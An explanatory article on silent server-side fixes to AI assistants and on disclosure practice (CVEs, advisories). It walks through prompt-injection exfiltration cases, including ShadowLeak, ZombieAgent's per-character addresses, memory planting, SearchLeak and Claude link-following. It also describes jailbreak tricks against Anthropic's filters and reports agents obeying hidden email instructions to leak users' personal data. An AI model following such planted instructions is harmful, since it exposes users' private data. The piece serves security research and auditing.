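# How fixes to deployed AI assistants are hidden from outside researchers, and what this means for security audits

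## Where a fix can be made in an AI assistant, and what outsiders can see of it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude and Grok are commercial services that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns it learned in training. The provider surrounds the model with other components, such as instructions that users normally never see, filters that check inputs and outputs, and connections to email and files. Security researchers regularly find flaws in these services. When a provider learns of a flaw, it can change the model or any of the other components to fix it. Most of these parts run on the provider's own computers, where outsiders cannot see them.

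A fix, or patch, is any change a provider makes to any part of an AI assistant to address a reported flaw. A researcher who finds that a reported attack no longer works learns little about the fix. The provider may have removed the weakness, or it may have blocked only one wording of the attack.

Two kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider has tried to prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft explains that injection works because models take in everything as one continuous stream of text and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from the material they are working on.

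### One request and one bad email

Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to summarise this morning's email. One message is from an attacker, who has hidden instructions in it using white text on a white background. The instructions are to find last month's message about salaries, copy its first lines into the web address of an image on the attacker's server, and display the image. If the model follows them, her browser tries to load the image, and the request sends the salary text to the attacker without her clicking anything. Microsoft (2025) lists this as one of several ways of extracting data that researchers have demonstrated, along with clickable links and tool calls.

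When a user asks an assistant to summarize her email, the request starts in the client software, the app or web page she types into. An input filter checks it, and a router picks the model that will answer. The provider's instructions, called the system prompt, are placed before her words. The model reads both and calls a tool that searches her mail, which returns the emails as more text for the model to read. The model writes a summary, an output filter checks it, and the client displays it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical application into eight such stages, with a loop in the middle where the model plans tool calls and the results flow back into its input. An attacker's text in an email enters in that loop, after any filter that checks only what the user typed. Some providers also check text from other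 sources. Anthropic, for example, reviews everything its Fable models read, including files and search results, and warns that "content you didn't type" can trigger a block.

The table gives one possible fix for the email leak at each layer. Its entries are inferences about the invented case.

| Layer | Fix | How fast | What it might break | What a tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client software | The app stops loading images from outside addresses | At once on a web page; in installed apps, as users update | Harmless images in answers | A missing picture; in an installed app, a new version number |
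| Input filter | A classifier throws out emails that contain instructions | Quick for a rule, slower for a retrained classifier | Honest mail such as "please forward this to accounts" | A refusal, a warning, or a summary with one email missing |
| Routing | Suspicious requests go to a different model | Quick | Answers for users whom the router flags by mistake | A refusal, or a change in the style of the answer |
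| System prompt | A new line forbids obeying text inside emails | Quick to write, slower to test | Requests to do what a colleague's email asks | A refusal or a clean summary |
| Model | More training on attacks of this kind | Slowest | Unrelated behaviour, in ways that are hard to foresee | A refusal or a clean summary |
| Tools and retrieval | The mail tool returns only this morning's messages | Quick, if the permission controls exist | Questions that need older mail | A confirmation box, or a reply that the text is unavailable |
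| Output filter | A rule strips image addresses from answers | Quick | Legitimate pictures and links | A gap, a placeholder or a refusal |

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that holds Google's rules about links, tool calls and user confirmation. Because of this, a "point fix", such as a pattern that removes a particular string, takes only a configuration change and ships faster than a new model could. Retraining a classifier first requires new synthetic attacks, some for training and some held back for validation.

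Providers do fix the model itself when they think it is worth the effort. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email that made the company's browser agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead of an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's own automated attacker found this attack. The company trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, rolled it out to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The announcement gives no identifier that would let users tell the new model from the old one.

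Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. System prompts and classifiers are probabilistic, as is Microsoft's "spotlighting", one form of which puts a special character between all the words of an untrusted document and tells the model to take no instructions from text marked that way. Blocking a route by which data can leave is deterministic. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that technique outright, then took similar steps against certain untrusted links. In the invented case, such a block keeps the salary text from leaving inside an image address, but the model still reads the attacker's instruction and may still follow it.

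### Why a refusal says so little

Suppose the researcher who reported the leak sends the same email a week later, and the assistant answers that it can't help with that. The input filter may have blocked the request, or the router may have passed it to a model that declined. The refusal could also have come from a new line in the system prompt, from retraining, or from an output filter that replaced a finished answer with a stock sentence.

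These fixes behave differently only when the attacker changes something. If a filter recognises only that one email, a translated version may get through. If a rule strips image addresses, the attacker can use a clickable link instead. A retrained model might resist most rewordings but still fail occasionally. The restricted mail tool would protect last month's salary message however the attacker worded the email, but it would not protect messages that arrived this morning.

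The provider decides how much a refusal reveals. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes fairly informative examples from Gemini, which replaces a dangerous link with the words "suspicious link removed", asks for confirmation before it deletes calendar events, and shows a yellow banner where it has withdrawn a whole reply. Anthropic's developer API returns "refusal" for both a filter's block and the model's own decision to decline, but a second field shows which filter acted.

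Routing is easier to miss, since the user still gets an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that classifiers send high-risk traffic from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. According to what appears to be an OpenAI statement on the forum page *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company was still planning to add notices telling users about this. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user described noticing that the assistant had become slow, switching on the client's logs, and finding GPT-5.2's name in them. This single report is plausible but unconfirmed.

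Anthropic likewise sends blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to another model, and users can see when this happens. For a while, users could not see when Fable 5's safeguard on requests about building frontier language models was applied. Anthropic made that safeguard visible after complaints, if *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* accurately reposts the company's developer account.

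### What ordinary software offers instead

When the maker of an ordinary program fixes a flaw, the fix arrives in a numbered version that people install. An outsider can keep the old version and compare it with the new one to see what changed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that most software patches touch only a few lines of code. For open-source programs with reproducible builds, anyone can rebuild the program from the published code and compare the result with the official copy bit by bit. With an AI assistant, outsiders can make such comparisons only for client-side fixes, which change software on the user's own machine. A server-side fix replaces the old version on the provider's computers, and outsiders have no copy of either version.

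Access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would give outside researchers only limited help. Zingg and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably infer a model's behaviour from its weights. They add that light retraining often fails to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. Researchers could compare two sets of weights to prove that something had changed, but they would still have to test whether the email trick worked.

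*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change that affects how a deployed system behaves, made without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. An unannounced filter change counts even if the model's weights stay the same. The paper's survey of nine providers leaves out the content of system prompts, because outsiders cannot inspect it, and routing, because no provider in the sample reports it in its responses. Under this definition, an update can be silent even if the provider mentions it publicly, as long as the disclosure isn't tied to a named version and date. For example, Microsoft has written of Copilot that in multiple cases "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced", a sentence that gives no layer, version or date.

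Ordinary software also has established practices for reporting and disclosing flaws. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the provider time to fix it, and publishes afterwards, usually on a date both sides have agreed on. A bug bounty pays for such reports; Microsoft and Google both run bounties that cover their AI products. The provider may then issue a security advisory, a public notice of what was vulnerable, in which versions, and what users should do. The flaw may also get a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track it. These practices developed for software that customers install, and the main purpose of most advisories is to get users to update. A server-side fix leaves customers with nothing to update, so a provider can skip the advisory without leaving anyone exposed. But customers then lose the chance to learn what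 was wrong, for how long, and whether their data got out.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

The best reason for secrecy is that details help attackers. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the browser agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders, and OpenAI calls this an "asymmetric advantage" over outside adversaries. The argument is strongest for weights. Anyone who holds them can easily strip out the safety training, according to Zingg and colleagues, and attacks designed with access to the weights can beat the best ones designed without it. For filters they find only "some evidence" that access raises an attacker's success, but an attacker with a private copy can keep trying wordings until one passes. The argument is weaker for system prompts. Reading one shows an attacker which sentence to work around, but a provider that needs that sentence to stay secret is relying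 heavily on a defence that only makes unwanted behaviour less likely.

A provider could also cite trade secrecy, user privacy and frequent releases as reasons to withhold details of a fix. Trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold weights, since a copy of them is a copy of the product. It is a weaker reason to withhold a filter's training data, and hardly a reason to withhold a system prompt line that forbids obeying emails. Privacy is a good reason to withhold attack logs that contain real mail, and to be careful with any filter or model trained on private conversations, because models can repeat their training data. It is no reason to withhold a system prompt that contains no user data. Frequent releases make disclosure harder for prompts and filters, which a provider can change by editing settings, more than for weights. But a provider that tracks its own changes could publish a dated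 line for each with little extra work. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist disclosure requirements for more commercial reasons: compliance costs, more exposure to audits, and the loss of the flexibility that silent updates give them.

None of this covers the date of a fix, the layer where it was made, or whether the provider also tested variants of the attack (changed forms that rely on the same weakness). An attacker whose malicious email has stopped working already knows that something changed.

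When people used DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, ChatGPT rewrote their requests without telling them. In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) granted that hidden rewriting makes a system harder to game, but objected that most independent research on closed models also relies on gaming them. Other critics of secrecy often argue that attackers can probe the system anyway.

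The reply is strong, but it leaves out how much effort probing takes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on testers Anthropic recruited through bounties to break the filters on its Claude models. Against an older filter they found four universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many forbidden requests, which took an average of 27 hours each. The only one they found against its first successor took 100 hours. An attacker with a copy of the filter could automate the search without risking an account. Providers deliberately make probing harder. According to the forum page on GPT-5.3-Codex, customers can lose access to the model because of suspicious traffic, and Anthropic presents a billing rule for blocked requests as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These measures can also affect honest testers. An auditor has a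 harder job than an attacker because the auditor wants to know that no email of a given kind works, while the attacker needs only one that does.

### What Anthropic published about its filter

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, also show how much a provider can disclose about a filter without giving it away. Their paper appeared in January 2026 with a plainer summary by Anthropic. It covers jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than leaked email.

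Anthropic describes two ways testers got past its older filter, which checked the user's input and the model's output separately. They split a harmful question into harmless fragments, for instance across the functions of a computer program, and had the model reassemble it. Or they had the model disguise its answer by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless by itself. Anthropic's first remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Testing then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 before, but the cost of running the filter rose by half.

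To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheap check in front. In the final design this is a *linear probe*. As the model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, its activations; the probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a second, separate classifier, and for that traffic the two scores combine:

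z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a raw score, before it is converted into a probability. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The filter flagged 0.05% of requests in live traffic.

Outsiders can use numbers like these to check the claims. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a much lower rate than the old filter's, but it is a single event. The old rate would give about 3.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent, which they weren't quite. The 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests in Anthropic's summary is measured against the 0.38% it reported for its first system. In the paper's own comparison, the old filter refused 0.073% of live traffic and an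 intermediate two-stage design refused 0.036%, less than the final design. According to a footnote, bounty testers found no universal jailbreaks for the intermediate design, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

It is less clear when the system began to block requests. The paper calls the December 2025 run on live traffic a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a filter scores requests without acting on them, while the summary calls it a month of deployment. The paper's main text says that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't say when blocking began. A researcher whose jailbreak stopped working that winter could learn from the paper in some detail how the new filter works, but not whether the filter stopped the attack.

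## ChatGPT and the ShadowLeak fix that was bypassed

In August 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw that let a single email pull private data out of ChatGPT, without announcing what it had changed. By late September the Radware researchers who had reported the flaw had found another way to leak the same kind of data, and OpenAI did not fix that until December. Most of what outsiders know about the August fix comes from Radware. The company sells security products and used both of its reports to advertise a trial of its own protection for AI agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that OpenAI's safeguards are not enough.

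### The first leak

The flaw was in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack much like the invented salary email. A message about a company restructuring carried hidden instructions to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, add them to the end of a web address, and open that address. Opening it sent the data to the attacker. To trigger the attack, the victim only had to ask Deep Research for a report on her email.

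Here the request came from OpenAI's own servers instead of the user's browser. An employer monitoring its staff's browsers and network would not have seen it, and blocking the ChatGPT app from loading images would not have stopped it.

Radware needed several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data, and refused again when the request was presented as the user's own. Then the researchers worked out which tool the agent used to open pages and told the agent to keep trying when that tool failed. The agent still would not put readable personal data into a web address, but it complied once the email told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security.

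Radware says the attack worked every time after that, but does not say how many times it tried. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) prints an email that closely matches the one in Radware's appendix and reports that it worked 50% of the time. Both figures could be right, since Radware had several versions of the email and OpenAI does not say when it ran its test.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bug bounty, and sent a more reliable version the next day. According to Radware's timeline, the flaw was fixed in early August with "No communication to us". Presumably Radware noticed because its attack stopped working. OpenAI marked the report as resolved on 3 September, and Radware published on 18 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*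 reports that OpenAI had said by early August that the flaw was fixed, which is hard to reconcile with Radware's timeline. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the bounty programme and spoke in general terms about improving safeguards, but did not say what the company had changed.

### Why ready-made addresses still leaked data

The only description of the August fix is Radware's interpretation in *ZombieAgent*, which OpenAI has not confirmed. According to Radware, ChatGPT would now open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, and refused to add anything to them even when told to. This inference is reasonable, because Radware then built an attack around the supposed rule and the attack worked. But ChatGPT's behaviour does not show which layer OpenAI changed.

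A rule like this stops ShadowLeak because the attacker does not know the employee's name in advance. The email can supply only the beginning of the address, and ChatGPT has to write the rest. If ChatGPT won't do that, the attacker's server receives a request with no data in it.

In the new attack, which Radware named ZombieAgent, the attacker's email contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit, and told ChatGPT to open the ones that spelled out the private text. ChatGPT followed the rule because it opened each address exactly as it appeared in the email. The attacker could read the text from the order of the page requests.

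The amount of data that can leak this way is easy to calculate. If ChatGPT picks from a list of N addresses and makes n requests, the attacker learns up to

n × log₂(N) bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, each request gives away about 5.2 bits, or one letter or digit. A rule against editing addresses puts no limit on either number.

Radware found a similar gap in the rules for ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores facts about a user between conversations. As Radware understood it, ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail), but it could read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A file shared with ChatGPT could therefore plant an instruction in memory to read the attacker's email before answering anything, and ChatGPT would then leak data in every later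 conversation.

Radware reported all this on 26 September 2025, eight days after it published ShadowLeak. Radware says that Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days and that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. The findings became public on 8 January 2026, when Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* covered them. In eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, a vice president at Radware, a security vendor, claims that companies cannot see what agents do in the cloud and that attackers are already exploiting this. But a Radware spokesperson had earlier told The Record that the company had not seen anyone use ShadowLeak in a real attack.

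The August fix blocked one way of getting data out. Both attacks work because ChatGPT reads text from strangers and may follow instructions in it, while also having access to private data and the ability to send requests to outside servers. As long as all of that stays true, an attacker can look for another way to get data out.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, show the same difference in a laboratory. They gave test agents a fake secret and mock tools that only recorded what the agents tried to send. One defence searched outgoing messages for the secret and stopped it every time it appeared in plain text or in an encoding the researchers had included in the search. When they tried ROT13, a simple letter substitution they had left out, the secret got through every time.

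Two other defences stopped the attacks, whatever the wording or encoding, without needing to recognise the secret. One allowed the agent to send data only to approved destinations. The other split the agent in two, so that the part reading the web page never held the secret. Both are hard to apply to a research assistant, which has to visit sites nobody has approved in advance and often has to decide its next step from what it has just read.

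### The index check and what it leaves open

Radware's timeline does not specify what OpenAI changed in December. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a rule that would stop ZombieAgent in the form Radware used. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open it. OpenAI's reasoning is that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain that user's data.

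OpenAI mentions neither ZombieAgent nor the December fix, so the connection is an inference. The dates are also unclear. Johann Rehberger, who has followed OpenAI's address checks for years, writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI introduced a first version in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025. The index check may have been new in the December fix, or it may have existed earlier and only then reached chats connected to Gmail.

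OpenAI promises only to stop the agent from quietly leaking data "through the URL itself". ChatGPT could still spell out private data by visiting public addresses in a particular order, even though none of the addresses contains that data. Rehberger points out that an attacker with a reasonably large website probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. With thousands of pages, each request would carry more data. He says OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. He had not tested the feature recently, so he was reasoning from how the rule works and did not demonstrate an attack. He suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make spelling out a word harder but would still let some data through.

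Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of what they build. The earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the check also covers Deep Research and the Atlas browser.

Radware has not published a retest of the December fix. Rahman and Kim did test ChatGPT, by asking it to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to reveal a planted secret. ChatGPT never revealed the secret in 48 valid attempts, but GPT-4o, which they take to be the model behind it, did so in up to 100% of attempts when they tested it outside ChatGPT. They could not tell which layer was responsible for the difference. They also looked for the secret only in the assistant's replies, and could not tell whether that is the easiest kind of leak to filter.

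The researchers connected no inbox, so the result is weak evidence about ZombieAgent. The sample is also small. An attack that works one time in fifty would have a 38% chance of failing in all 48 attempts.

### What a reviewer would have needed to know

A reviewer could have foreseen ZombieAgent from two facts about the August fix: ChatGPT opened addresses only exactly as given, and it treated an address in a stranger's email as one it had been given. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) had already described nearly the same rule and a way around it 14 months before the fix. Schwartzman gave ChatGPT a list of addresses, one per age group, and had it open the one that matched the user's age. He then extended the method to send a postal code digit by digit. In 2023, Rehberger had described the idea of using one address per letter.

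Schwartzman had also warned OpenAI, reporting his attack through Bugcrowd, where it was judged "non applicable". MITRE, which runs the CVE system, told him it could not issue an identifier because ChatGPT is a web application that customers do not control. A reviewer searching the CVE database in August 2025 would not have found the attack.

ChatGPT already refused to edit addresses in 2024, yet ShadowLeak worked in 2025. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI launched Deep Research without the older rule and added it in August. Radware had noticed no comparable limits on the addresses the agent could open. A reviewer would therefore also want to know which parts of the product a rule covers and how many addresses the agent may open for one request. In 2024 the limit was ten, so Schwartzman's method could leak ten characters per request.

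Publishing the rule would have helped attackers a little, by saving them the time needed to discover it. Radware discovered it from outside within about eight weeks of the fix, and the way around it was already public. OpenAI evidently accepted this kind of risk in January 2026, when it published the index check. It has a better case for withholding how the crawler chooses pages and how soon it picks up a new one, because an attacker could use those details to get addresses approved. OpenAI could still show them to a reviewer in confidence.

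Outsiders may miss the gap even when a company publishes its rule. In September 2025 Anthropic published a similar rule, under which Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that came from earlier searches and page visits. Anthropic warned that some risk remained. The software developer Simon Willison read the rule, ran a test on the Claude app and concluded that the page-opening tool could not be used to leak data.

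Ten months later Willison reported that another researcher, Ayush Paul, had done it. Claude was allowed to follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site that got it to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links, one letter at a time. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped Claude from following such links. The published rule had said Claude could follow them, but an experienced reader missed that. Because the rule was public, Willison could still explain which part had failed and what Anthropic had changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the August fix.

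### Tenable's memory advisory

Another security company, Tenable, explains in its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (TRA-2025-11) that ChatGPT passes browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. An attacker could get round this separation by leaving instructions in the comments on a web page. SearchGPT would repeat the instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT would then follow them, adding to or leaking the user's memories. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times, but its timeline records no answer to any of those requests.

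The advisory still lists the flaw as unpatched, but the last entry in its timeline dates from 16 March 2025. In November 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported seven Tenable findings in ChatGPT and said that OpenAI had addressed some of them. SecurityBrief UK reported Tenable's view that several remained unpatched in ChatGPT-5. Neither report shows whether OpenAI has fixed the memory flaw. In September 2025 Radware could still plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, but it used a shared file rather than a web page. The advisory is therefore good evidence that the flaw was unpatched in March 2025, but weak evidence that it is still unpatched in October 2026.

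OpenAI was more forthcoming about a different flaw, which involved text placed in a link to ChatGPT. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* shows a fix reaching 1% of users on 22 April 2025. A researcher who retested that day would almost certainly have been using the old version. OpenAI told Tenable on 30 April that everyone had the fix, but Tenable found on 6 May that the flaw remained. Two days later, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas on how to fix it.

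## Microsoft 365 Copilot: three server-side fixes, disclosed differently

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software and can read a company's email, calendars and files. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft fixed three Copilot flaws on its own servers. Two of them, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, let an attacker take data out of a company, and Microsoft published a CVE for each. The third let employees read files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log, the record of who opened what. Microsoft published no CVE for that flaw, although it meant customers could no longer trust their audit logs.

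Most of the dates come from the people who found the flaws. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by Zack Korman, describes the audit-log flaw. For *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Aim Security, which found EchoLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) covers the most recent flaw. All three companies sell security products or training.

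| | Audit-log flaw | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Zack Korman of Pistachio; possibly Zenity a year earlier | Aim Security | Varonis |
| Reported to Microsoft | 4 July 2025 | January 2025 | No date published |
| Fixed | Copilot's behaviour changed by 10 July 2025; full fix due on 17 August | First attempt in April 2025; finished in May or June | By 4 June 2026 |
| What Microsoft published | No CVE and no notice to customers | CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June 2025 | CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026 |
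| What Microsoft told customers to do | Nothing, as it sent no notice | No action needed | No action needed |
| What an outsider can check afterwards | Whether new summaries appear in the log | Whether the reported attack still works | Whether the reported attack still works; whether old web logs contain such links |

### Which cloud flaws get a CVE

Microsoft can assign CVEs to its own products, and it now does so for some services that customers do not control. MITRE refused Schwartzman a CVE for ChatGPT because customers do not control that service. Microsoft used to be stricter. Its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company had been following a 2019 rule that allowed CVEs for cloud flaws that needed "customer or peer action to resolve".

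Microsoft dropped the condition in June 2024. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) promises CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. These entries carry a tag that lets customers filter them out. heise's *AI assistant* links the promise to an earlier attack in which presumably Chinese attackers stole a master key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

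Microsoft's promise covers only flaws that Microsoft itself rates critical. The CVE programme's rule, which Microsoft quoted in its announcement, is wider. Under the rule, a company should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires "action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". (A CNA is an organisation that can assign CVEs, such as Microsoft.) Microsoft can depart from the rule because it is worded as a "should".

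Outsiders would struggle to predict those ratings. Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. STAR Labs (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, from March 2026, that scored higher, at 7.1, but was rated only "important". It still got a CVE, presumably because it affected apps on users' devices and customers had to install updates.

### The missing log entries

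Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log shows that Copilot opened the file on her behalf. Korman noticed on 4 July 2025 that some summaries left no such entry. He could cause this on purpose by asking Copilot not to link to the file. He found the gap by accident while testing a Pistachio feature that depends on the log, so ordinary users had probably triggered it without knowing.

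Microsoft began trying to reproduce the problem on 7 July. When Korman went back on 10 July to gather more evidence, Copilot behaved differently, although the status of his report had not changed. He asked what was going on, and Microsoft moved the report to its next stage without an explanation. On 2 August it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after. heise describes the July change as an apparent silent fix, but also reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw only in August. Microsoft may have partly fixed the flaw in July and finished the work in August. If so, nobody outside the company knows which summaries still went unlogged in the five weeks between.

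Korman also asked when the flaw would get a CVE. Microsoft answered that it assigns CVEs when customers need to take action, which was roughly the policy it had given up 14 months earlier. Korman sent Microsoft a link to its newer policy, from 2024. Microsoft then said that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", which was the first he had heard of any rating. Korman accepts that this answer fits the 2024 policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

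After publishing, Korman added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same flaw a year before. Decent evidence supports part of this. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports Bargury's claims that attackers could take data out through Copilot without producing logs and that Microsoft's red team, its in-house group of attackers, knew about his talks. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* includes a demonstration in which Bargury's colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat reaches sensitive content "without leaving a trace".

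Zenity publicly demonstrated unlogged access in August 2024, and Microsoft had ample opportunity to notice. It is less certain that anyone filed a formal report or that the technique was the same. If it was, the logs were unreliable for at least a year.

### Two leaks with a CVE each

Like ShadowLeak, EchoLeak was a prompt injection by email that needed no click from the victim. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

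Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but discovered further problems in May. Goldman reports that the whole repair took five months from January, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised the patch in May. These accounts could both be right if Microsoft finished the patch in May and completed the rollout in June. Aim held back its research until Microsoft was done, so the flaw was not public while the April fix was incomplete. Microsoft published its advisory on the same day as Aim's report, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

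SearchLeak needed one click, on a link to Microsoft's own website. Varonis built it from three weaknesses:

- Copilot's search page treated text inside the link as instructions, so the attacker could tell Copilot to search the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address.
- Copilot neutralised dangerous output only once an answer was complete. By then the victim's browser had already requested the image.
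- The browser would load images only from approved sites, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was one of them, and Bing could be made to fetch the attacker's address.

Varonis had already seen the link trick in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the business version. Microsoft's earlier block on image leaks evidently did not cover this route.

### Whether a CVE is any use when there is nothing to install

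A writer on the security blog avleonov asked what use a CVE is once a vendor has fixed a cloud service for everyone. Bob Huber, Tenable's chief security officer, made a similar point to TechTarget in 2022 but was much more concerned about transparency than about CVEs.

CVEs also take time to read. *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a tracking page for SearchLeak, links to a CrowdStrike report that counts 206 flaws in Microsoft's June 2026 security release. A security team with that many to review may not want extra entries that require no action, though Microsoft's filter addresses most of this objection.

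The argument nearly holds for EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and if that is true, customers had nothing to do, though they had to take Microsoft's word for it. But customers could do something about SearchLeak. Varonis advised security teams to watch for Copilot links that carry instructions, and a company that keeps its web logs could also search them for older links of this kind. Microsoft's advisory contains no such suggestion.

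The argument fails for the audit-log flaw, because Microsoft's fix made Copilot log new summaries but did not restore the missing entries. Suppose a saleswoman left for a competitor in June 2025. Her old employer might have checked whether she had opened the client list, found nothing in the log, and dropped the matter. It was unsafe to conclude that she hadn't opened the list, and the fix did not change that. The employer needed to know that an empty log for that period proved very little. The same is true of a hospital that relies on the log to meet American health privacy rules, or a company that has used it as evidence in a lawsuit.

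This is the "risk assessment by parties other than" the supplier that the CVE rule mentions and Microsoft's policy omits. A flaw below critical severity can still require decisions that only customers can make.

Whether customers could have reconstructed what was missing depends partly on whether the log still recorded the request itself. Korman says the log was empty, while heise describes an empty log entry. If heise is right, a company could search for Copilot requests that list no file and ask the employees involved, though many of these would be ordinary questions. Chat history is not a reliable substitute for the log. Korman wanted a screenshot of the flaw occurring by accident, but Copilot had cut the old conversation short.

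Microsoft had agreed that Korman could publish the method the day after the fix, so secrecy doesn't explain its silence either. Only customers who happened to read his post or the press coverage learned that their logs might be wrong. A CVE would have reached more of them. A direct message to administrators giving the affected dates would have too, and would probably have been more useful.

### What an auditor can learn from an entry

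*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak. It gives auditors the product, the broad type of flaw (command injection), and Microsoft's severity rating and statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. It also dates the fix to no later than 4 June, when Microsoft published the entry and described the flaw as "fully mitigated".

It does not give the date of the fix or how long the flaw had existed. It also does not say what Microsoft changed, which matters because SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses, and repairing any one of them would have stopped it. If Microsoft only stopped Bing from fetching outside addresses, attackers could still use a link to give Copilot instructions, and would need just one new way to send data out. If Microsoft stopped Copilot from obeying text in links, all attacks of that kind would be much harder. The entry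 is consistent with either repair, and Varonis reports only that Microsoft patched the flaw.

EchoLeak's entry has the same gaps. The copy in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has a dash in place of the version number. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025, around the time of its first attempted fix, but the record mentions neither that attempt nor the problems that followed. An auditor with only the record would assume that Microsoft's first fix worked.

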